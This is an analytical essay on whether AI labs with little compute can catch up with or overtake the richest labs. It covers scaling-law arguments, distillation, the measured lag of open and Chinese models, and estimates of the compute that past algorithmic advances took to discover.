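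China's largest data centers give a sense of how hard the bigger gap would be to close. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images and worked out its power from the heat that equipment could remove. They then used the power and Huawei's chip sales to estimate how many chips the site probably held. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute.

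In August 2024, the world's largest AI data center was the size of Huawei's Horinger data center, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is below the record in February 2025.

The compute ratio between two data centers can differ from the ratio between two developers, because large sites may serve several customers and Chinese labs can rent chips through the cloud or smuggle them in. But a Chinese lab that relies on domestic chips faces a shortage that goes well beyond one site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

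Leaders of the poorer labs differ on their prospects. Ho quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, was more hopeful in August 2026. According to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026), Yan said that the next stage of competition would depend not only on the scale of compute but also on defining the right problem and choosing an effective technical path. Yan also listed continued scaling as a factor, so he was not claiming that ideas can replace compute.

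### Does wealth cause discovery?

The weakest part of Ho's case is the inference from past advances. Three major ones came from rich labs, but that could be true even if the labs' chips did not contribute to them.

Suppose that 80 percent of the people capable of such a discovery already work at rich labs because the pay is good. If each advance is equally likely to come from any of them, the chance that all three come from rich labs is

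$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

A clean sweep is then about as surprising as a coin landing heads. The list may also be biased, because an advance becomes famous when somebody uses it in a large and impressive model, and rich labs build most of those. And some of the causation runs backwards. OpenAI's discoveries helped it raise the money that made it so rich. (This fits Google less well, since it was making a fortune from advertising long before the transformer.)

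Tracking researchers as they move between labs could help separate the two explanations. If chips matter most, people should discover more after joining a richer lab and less after leaving one. If talent matters most, they should do about as well anywhere that can pay for a reasonable number of experiments. Ho mentions people leaving OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, and others leaving universities for rich companies. But Ho uses these moves to show that knowledge spreads both ways, and doesn't compare what the researchers achieved before and after. Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI to found Core Automation may eventually provide such a comparison.

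Meta has spent heavily on both chips and people. Ho wrote in April 2026 that the results of its hiring spree weren't yet known. By September, the top three models on Epoch AI's index all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Meta had ended 2025 with nearly as many chips as Anthropic. Meta's experience is some evidence that heavy spending doesn't quickly produce the best model, though having the best model isn't the same as having made a discovery.

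Whether rich labs lead because of their chips or their people hardly matters for predicting who will lead next year, since they have both and can try to hire anyone who makes a discovery elsewhere. But it matters a great deal to a start-up deciding whether it has a chance, because talent is much cheaper than compute. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. A hundred researchers at $350,000 each would cost $35 million a year, which is what Anthropic spent on compute about every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026.

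Star researchers cost far more than that, and some choose an employer partly for its chips. Still, a company with a billion dollars can afford an excellent small team but can't come close to matching Anthropic's compute. The record Ho cites is a good reason to bet on the rich labs over any one challenger, but not to dismiss a team that has the right people and enough compute to test its ideas.

The distinction between buying chips and hiring talent may not last, because labs increasingly use their own models to do research. In April 2026, Ho described the gains from this as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to grow within a few years. By October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that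 Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

A lab can use coding agents heavily without those agents discovering new methods, and a company selling shares has an incentive to exaggerate the importance of its plans. But if models do become good at finding algorithmic advances, a lab with ten times the compute could run ten times as many capable AI researchers, and a poor lab would lack talent for the same reason it lacks chips. It could rent the leaders' models, but only at the leaders' prices, and the leaders could keep their strongest models for themselves.

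## The case that followers catch up without overtaking

The richest labs could stay in front for good while other developers reach each new capability a few months later. On this view, whatever makes AI cheaper to build lets more people afford to build last year's best model, but it also lets the biggest spenders build something better.

### One improvement with two effects

Pilz and colleagues start from what a developer spends. The price of hardware determines how much compute a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that compute yields:

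$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here i is investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance p. Both functions improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months.

Algorithmic improvements have both an access effect (a given level of performance costs less) and a performance effect (a given budget buys better performance). OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. But by then, a developer with $4.6 million could train a better model than GPT-3.

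Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers with fixed budgets: a big spender, a smaller company and an individual. At first, none of them can build a model with "Capability X". After one round of improvements the big spender can, after a second the smaller company can, and after a third the individual can. By then both companies have moved on to better models, so the developers' order hasn't changed even though all three have X.

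The example almost guarantees that result, because if everyone's money turns into performance at the same rate, whoever spends most must lead. Pilz and colleagues expect the real rates to favor big spenders, who keep their advances secret and in some cases design their own chips. But the example also leaves out the followers' main advantages, the ability to copy methods and to learn from models they didn't train.

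The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody can have a useful lead at that task. In other fields a tiny lead is worth a lot, as when a slightly faster trading program exploits a price difference before its rivals can.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on a training run. One spends $1,000 every year, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. A scaling law from 2022, known as Chinchilla, turns compute into error:

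$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and C is effective compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and the other term is the avoidable error.

The paper assumes that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. Both developers benefit, so effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year on the fixed budget and 14-fold a year on the growing one. Both start with about 10²⁰ FLOP, which leaves an avoidable error of 0.85. After t years the difference between them is

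$$\Delta L = 0.85\left(3.92^{-0.155t} - 14^{-0.155t}\right)$$

| Years | Growing budget | Avoidable error, fixed budget | Avoidable error, growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks. By year 10 the second developer is spending 336,000 times as much as the first and has removed only 0.09 more of the error.

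The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.057 from an older scaling law, the difference takes about ten years to peak. The growing budget can't keep increasing at this rate, since it would reach $113 trillion after 20 years, roughly the world's annual output. But Gundlach and colleagues find that halting the growth after five years barely changes the difference in loss.

Real compute-poor labs can raise their spending above $1,000. Suppose a lab always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Under the same scaling law, its avoidable error is always 10^0.155, or about 1.43, times the leader's. As the leader's error falls toward zero, the difference between the two labs' errors does too, but the ratio stays at 1.43.

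### Whether a smaller gap in error is a smaller gap in ability

In the table, the difference in error falls after year 3.3 while the ratio keeps rising. Which of these a user would notice depends on the work. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model of a long task, in which every step has to go right. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε and the user insists on a success rate of q, the longest task the model can handle has about

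$$n \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. Cut the mistakes to a seventh and the tasks can be seven times as long. If mistakes per step fall in line with avoidable error, the big spender can handle tasks about twice as long as its rival's at year 3.3 and about seven times as long at year 10, although its advantage in loss has more than halved. The formula is an idealization, since a good agent can notice a mistake and go back.

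Fogelson and colleagues turn this into a general test. Let P be some measure of performance, and let two developers' effective compute grow by factors of b and a per year, with b larger than a. The measure is "meek" if the gap between them eventually vanishes:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^tC_0) - P(a^tC_0)\right] = 0$$

Every measure with a ceiling passes, including any test with a top score of 100 percent. A measure without a ceiling generally passes only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which rises by only about 0.7 (using natural logs) when C goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

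Chess shows how much the choice of measure matters. A chess engine on a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger engine is no better at beating people, though it is still better at beating other engines.

In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues assume that every model learns from the same fixed body of human text, which can teach only so many abilities. They say they are uncertain what happens once models train on their own synthetic data or by reinforcement learning, which the leading labs now use heavily. Their evidence is also mixed. Models in a fixed price range had moved closer to the best ones by 2025, but when they compared models by size, the gap looked constant or even wider.

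Convergence wouldn't change which developer is first. If a contract goes to the highest-scoring model, a developer with the same methods as its rivals and more compute wins it, however small its lead.

### Copying from hints

The theory assumes that advances reach everyone, and followers can get them in several ways. The best-documented case of copying from hints comes from biology. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won the field's main contest, CASP14, in late 2020. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture, loss functions or training tricks. DeepMind published those details the same day RoseTTAFold came out.

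With the hints, the small academic team behind RoseTTAFold got most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in well under a year, but it remained clearly second. RoseTTAFold scored about 80.3 percent on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 about 90.2, where 100 is a perfect match with the real shape. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold's training took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹. Nobody knows how well the academics would have done with twice the compute, but Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient of the two.

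Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The rumor that Anthropic needed only two weeks to copy o1 probably understates the delay, because OpenAI likely finished the model some time before announcing it.

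o1's imitators benefited partly from knowing that its approach worked. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did. A lab that knows an approach works can put effort into it without worrying that it is a dead end.

Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that this had become the main way for advances to leave the big labs, which had largely stopped publishing them. But researchers who join the big labs bring methods with them too.

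Economists find that companies benefit substantially from each other's research. Ho cites an estimate that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. That is hard to translate into compute, but it doesn't sound like enough to cancel a tenfold gap. If copying could replace research, followers would probably also have stopped paying for research, but MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

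### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation favors followers more, because the developer of the best model has no better model to learn from. The term originally meant training a small model on a large model's probabilities for every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the text the large model produces, and most people now call training on that text distillation too.

DeepSeek demonstrated this clearly with R1. It trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI gives the results on three tests: AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students; MATH, a set of mostly easier contest problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

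| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Results on MATH alone overstate how far distillation reduces the need for big models. The 7-billion-parameter student comes within five points of its teacher on MATH but trails it by 24 points on AIME and 22 on GPQA. The smallest student is not far above chance on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers. Ho finds that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute when measured by GPQA, and hundreds of times or more when measured by MATH.

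Savings across a broad range of abilities are smaller. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5's only about 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require recalling many facts.

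From this patchy evidence, Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Ho would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Even with distillation, the developer of a reasoning model probably still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, and that takes chips and a supply of suitable problems.

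### How fast the cost of matching a model falls

Together, these routes determine how quickly the compute needed to reach a known level of ability falls. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, tried to measure that speed in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Their analysis combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten tests.

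The method records each time a model reaches a given score, such as 30, with less training compute than any model before it, then fits a line through those records. For a score of 30, the compute required fell about 17-fold a year. Across scores from 5 to 60, the median decline was 16-fold a year and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold. At the weighted average rate, the compute needed to match a given model halves every two months.

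The individual results vary widely. The compute used to reach a score of 50 fell only twofold a year, while the compute used to reach 45 fell 30,000-fold a year. This is partly because some models use more compute than they need to reach a given score. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, too soon for a tenfold improvement in methods to explain the difference.

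A critic responding to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and another compute-hungry model, Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the whole result. Removing both left the median at 16-fold and lowered the average to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. It is harder to answer the objections that developers may have tuned later models to the tests, and that reasoning models owe some of their performance to compute used at run time, which training compute doesn't include. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the truth lies between 2-fold and 200-fold. That range is so wide that I would trust only the direction, which is that the training compute needed to match an existing model falls quickly, probably by more than threefold a year.

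The standard earlier estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year, from Ho and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range from several-fold to perhaps tenfold or more a year, and suggests that better data may account for most of the progress.

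The rate at which followers catch up doesn't measure how fast the leaders' own methods improve. A follower can train on a stronger model's outputs and already knows that its target is reachable, while the leader has neither advantage. Measuring progress at the frontier also requires estimating how well the old methods would have performed with today's compute. Even if the 20-fold figure is right for followers, the leader's methods could be improving much more slowly.

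The estimate helps explain why followers trail by months instead of years. Suppose a lab has a tenth of the compute that the leader used for some model, and that amount never grows. If the compute needed to match the model falls 16-fold a year, the lab will have enough after ten months. If it falls 60-fold a year, the lab will have enough in less than seven.

### How far behind the followers are

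Measured lags are about that size. Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months by taking the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 and finding the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, and requiring the open model to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with would lengthen the lag to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

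Open models look further behind on tests that their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

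In cybersecurity, the gap has narrowed. The UK's AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, within the institute's range for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

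A developer can lead at one kind of work and still trail at another. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which, according to the evaluator Arena, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline partly on that result. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities significantly below those of the newest frontier models.

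Percentage gaps can also be misleading. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and US models at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the measure worries me more than the source. If the scores have a ceiling, Fogelson and colleagues' result implies that the gap in scores must eventually shrink, whether or not the gap in the abilities people care about does.

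A follower can be only a few months behind the leader and still score well below it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one widely used index in June, a level GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier. By June, Claude Fable 5 was at 60. These figures leave out models that the leading labs have built but not released.

The lag may soon grow. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs.

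### How much distillation explains

That crackdown came after Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic alleged that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. At around 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to turn Qwen models into reasoning models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

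On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors.

People who accept that distillation happened still disagree about how much it matters. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

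The public evidence doesn't settle this. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the allegations. A model trained on another model's ordinary answers might well have such gaps, but so might one whose developer had concentrated on coding and neglected cybersecurity. Analysts have also searched models' output for words and phrases characteristic of other models. One interpretation of the results is that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's as a source of training text. But Ho, who mentions this work, has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's data.

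I lean toward thinking that distillation explains much of the short lag, but not all of it. It is the only route that clearly helps followers more than leaders, and 100 billion tokens is plenty. But no amount of Claude's text provides the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek has published its own methods that other labs found useful. The crackdown should provide better evidence. If distillation is the main reason for the short lag, cutting it off should lengthen the lag noticeably within a generation or two of models. The chip shortage would have the same effect, so a longer lag wouldn't show which was responsible, but an unchanged lag would be strong evidence against the official's claim.

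### From catching up to overtaking

Copying, hiring and distillation all start from something another lab has already done. Doing them faster shortens the follower's delay but can't put it ahead. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would spend those months on the next one. The leaders can also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, so a follower that is getting close can no longer distill from them.

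Distilling from several labs is a partial exception. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are each strongest at different things, so a follower could in principle learn from all three and then improve on the result with its own reinforcement learning. That might well produce more wins in specific areas, like Kimi K3's. But leading across the board would take capabilities that none of the teachers had, and distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to develop those, so the follower would again face the full tenfold gap.

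Catching up can still make a later overtaking more likely. It removes the follower's need to make up for the leader's secret methods, and it saves compute. If matching an existing model would take a small lab's entire compute budget, and distillation cuts that to a quarter, the lab can spend the other three quarters on its own ideas, starting from a strong model instead of a weak one.

A follower a few months behind can still sell its models. Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, although most of Claude's users don't go through it. A lab that spends its revenue on enough chips stops being compute-poor. It could then overtake the leaders without any breakthrough, but that wouldn't show that a better algorithm can substitute for compute. A lab that stays compute-poor still needs a large private advance to overtake them,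 and has to find it with the experiments its compute allows.

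## How much compute it takes to discover an advance

Byrnes thinks researchers can find a much better learning algorithm with toy models, while Ho expects the lab that runs the most and largest experiments to find it. If discovering a big advance takes nearly as much compute as using it, a compute-poor lab will rarely discover it first. If discovery takes a few chips and a good idea, having ten times the compute is a much smaller advantage. Research papers usually describe the experiments behind a method, which makes it possible to estimate how much compute past advances took to discover.

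### What 36 advances cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first systematic estimate of how much compute it takes to discover an advance. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, and in the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results.

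| Compute in the original paper | Innovations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | ZeRO, which divides a model's memory needs among many chips |
| Under 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 | The transformer |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 4 | FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | 6 | Grouped-query attention, which saves memory when a model writes text |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 5 | Fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to complete gaps in text |
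| Over 10²³ | 7 | The Chinchilla scaling law |

The entry on the list that used the most compute, a method for predicting several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP. At the 2025 price of roughly $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, that would cost about $260,000. All the experiments on the list together would cost about $1 million.

Most of the innovations that took negligible compute to discover are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Developers can check them without training a whole model because the result is mathematically identical. But testing them can require many chips for a short time. Tests of one method for spreading training across a cluster used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s, which a small lab would have to rent.

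Barnett found that the compute behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding cases where the compute was negligible. The computation chips provided per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending per innovation roughly doubled annually. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would cost about $670,000 at 2025 prices.

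The leading labs' compute has grown faster than that, with OpenAI's quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025. The slower growth may also reflect how much compute researchers had more than how much they needed.

Barnett found that either capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 or limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

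The result for eight H100s is probably too optimistic, because the catalogue gives hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations and most of the other 13 used a lot of compute (11 took more than 5 × 10²¹ FLOP). But a researcher with fewer chips can often run them for longer.

A bigger problem is that papers rarely report failed experiments. Barnett therefore treats his totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though not on what they needed, since they could have used less. He also counts every innovation equally, whether its gain was 2 percent or 20x. If the few large advances took the most compute, a compute cap that allowed half the innovations could still have prevented most of the progress.

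### The claim that the largest advances needed large compute

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), from a group at the University of Chicago, argues that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate".

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it gives large gains at high compute but little or none at low compute. The study estimated the gains from seven advances using earlier papers, then tested five of them on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

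The two compute-dependent methods tested both change attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier words. Sparse attention uses only some of those words, and multi-query attention stores less information about them. The compute-independent methods were FlashAttention, RoPE (a way of representing word order) and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range.

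| Advance | Classification | Gain estimated from earlier papers | Measured gain, 50 million parameters | Measured gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50x | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11x | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7x | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1x | 0.67x | 0.93x |
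| RoPE | Independent | 1.7x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.7x | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1x | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| The last three together | Independent | Not estimated | 3.5x | 1.8x |

A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. Sanderson and colleagues see the expected pattern in these results, because the two compute-dependent methods made training less efficient for the smaller model and left efficiency roughly unchanged for the larger one.

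The experiments only weakly support that claim. The two advances with the largest estimated gains weren't tested. The supposedly independent gains fell from 3.5x to 1.8x when the model doubled in size, although by definition they should stay about the same. Two model sizes are also very few for finding a trend. Training stopped after 50,000 steps, but the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish learning.

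Some of the study's numbers are also inconsistent. On the larger model, sparse attention and multi-query attention reached a lower error than the baseline (3.418 and 3.535, compared with 3.542). Under the study's formula, a method that reaches the baseline's error within the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1, but the table lists gains of 0.96 and 0.93 for these two methods.

The transformer estimate is a more serious problem for Josephson's claim. Sanderson and colleagues got their 20–50x figure from the experiments in the original 2017 paper. If those experiments were small, the transformer was already worth 20x or more at small scale.

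A published reply to Josephson makes this objection more broadly. Its writer counts the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention as the study's three largest advances, and says all three began with experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100 at full speed performs that much computation in about three hours.

### The experiments behind the transformer

The transformer paper, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, reports its hardware precisely enough to check. The team trained everything on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The base model took 12 hours, and the paper assumes that each chip sustained 9.5 trillion operations a second:

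$$8 \times 9.5\times10^{12} \times 43{,}200 \approx 3.3\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That model beat every published system at translating English into German. The best of those systems, a combination of several networks of an older design, had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 23 times as much. A bigger transformer, trained for 3.5 days with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, beat the same system by more than two points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

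The paper also reports 18 variations on the base model, with changes such as fewer layers or a different way of representing word order. If each took as long to train as the base model, all the translation runs in the paper would have taken about 17 days on the machine and used about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Barnett's estimate is lower, at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

There were certainly more runs than that. A note in the paper credits Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants". *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) gives some idea of how much work can go unreported. Its best English-to-Czech model trained for eight days on eight chips, but the experiments for the article took about four years of chip time, or 23 times as much.

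If the Google team used a hundred times the compute it reported, the total would be about 10²² FLOP, which would cost roughly $7,000 at 2025 prices. Assuming price-performance improved by a factor of 1.3 each year, the same compute would have cost around $60,000 in 2017, which many university groups could have afforded.

Sanderson and colleagues cite research on speech models in which the older LSTM design was more efficient than transformers at small scale. But to discover the transformer, a small team needed only to see a large gain at a size it could afford to train, even if LSTMs did better at other sizes. Vaswani and colleagues saw such a gain overnight.

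### The other two advances

Mixture of experts divides part of a model into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) tested this on about 829 million words of text. The large model that used the least compute trained for 15 hours on 16 Nvidia K40 chips, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the speed the paper measured. It beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data while using 6 percent as much computation per word.

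The paper's translation experiments were larger. One multilingual model trained for 12 days on 64 chips, probably using 5 × 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The reply's figure of 10¹⁹ is too low for that run, but fair for the runs that first showed the method working.

Multi-query attention mainly makes a finished model cheaper to use. A transformer generates one token at a time, and at each step the chip has to reload stored information about all the earlier tokens, which can take longer than the arithmetic. In the standard design, each of several attention heads has its own stored information. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one copy, so there is less to load.

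Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out the benefit on paper before measuring it. Under his simplifying assumptions, the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic changes from the first expression to the second:

$$\frac{n}{d}+\frac{1}{b} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{d}+\frac{n}{dh}+\frac{1}{b}$$

Here n is the length of the text, d is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, b is the number of texts it processes together, and h is the number of heads. For long texts, the n/d term slows the model most, and sharing divides it by h. Shazeer then trained models with about 200 million parameters, each in two or three hours on a 32-core cluster of Google's own chips. Sharing cut the time to write a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, with a slight loss of quality.

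The benefit of multi-query attention was plain in a small model. Josephson's claim that it wasn't apparent at first may mostly reflect what people cared about in 2019, when few companies were serving huge models to millions of users. The Chicago experiments measured only training efficiency, which multi-query attention was never meant to improve.

The reply is therefore right about all three advances. Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in smaller experiments. They say their classification concerns where the largest benefits appear, which is separate from how much compute discovery takes.

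Noam Shazeer helped write all three papers, which fits talent as an explanation for rich labs' lead at least as well as it fits compute. Google's money may still have mattered, since it paid for a team that could spend months on an unproven design.

These examples are biased toward large advances, which are easier to notice in small experiments. A gain of 5 percent can disappear in the random variation between runs. But large advances also matter most for whether a developer with little compute can overtake a resource-rich lab.

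The bigger gap in the evidence is that Barnett's catalogue leaves out everything after pretraining, so it doesn't cover how much compute OpenAI used to discover reasoning models. That discovery may have required a strong language model to begin with.

### From an idea to a full training run

Having an idea, showing that it works on a small model and confirming that it still works on a large one take very different amounts of compute. The idea may need none. When Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing older network designs with attention, part of the advantage could be seen without running an experiment, because the older networks have to process a sentence one word at a time, while attention handles all the words at once.

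Small demonstrations of the three advances took about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, but later versions took far more. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one copy of the stored information. This is a compromise between the standard design and Shazeer's. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted existing models to Shazeer's design with 5 percent of their original training compute, and found that the compromise was almost as fast as Shazeer's design and came closer to the original quality. Barnett estimates that their experiments took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts took 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the largest 2017 translation run.

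A lab that copies a published method may still want to retest it. Barnett estimates that the original work on fill-in-the-middle took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP and that DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check it.

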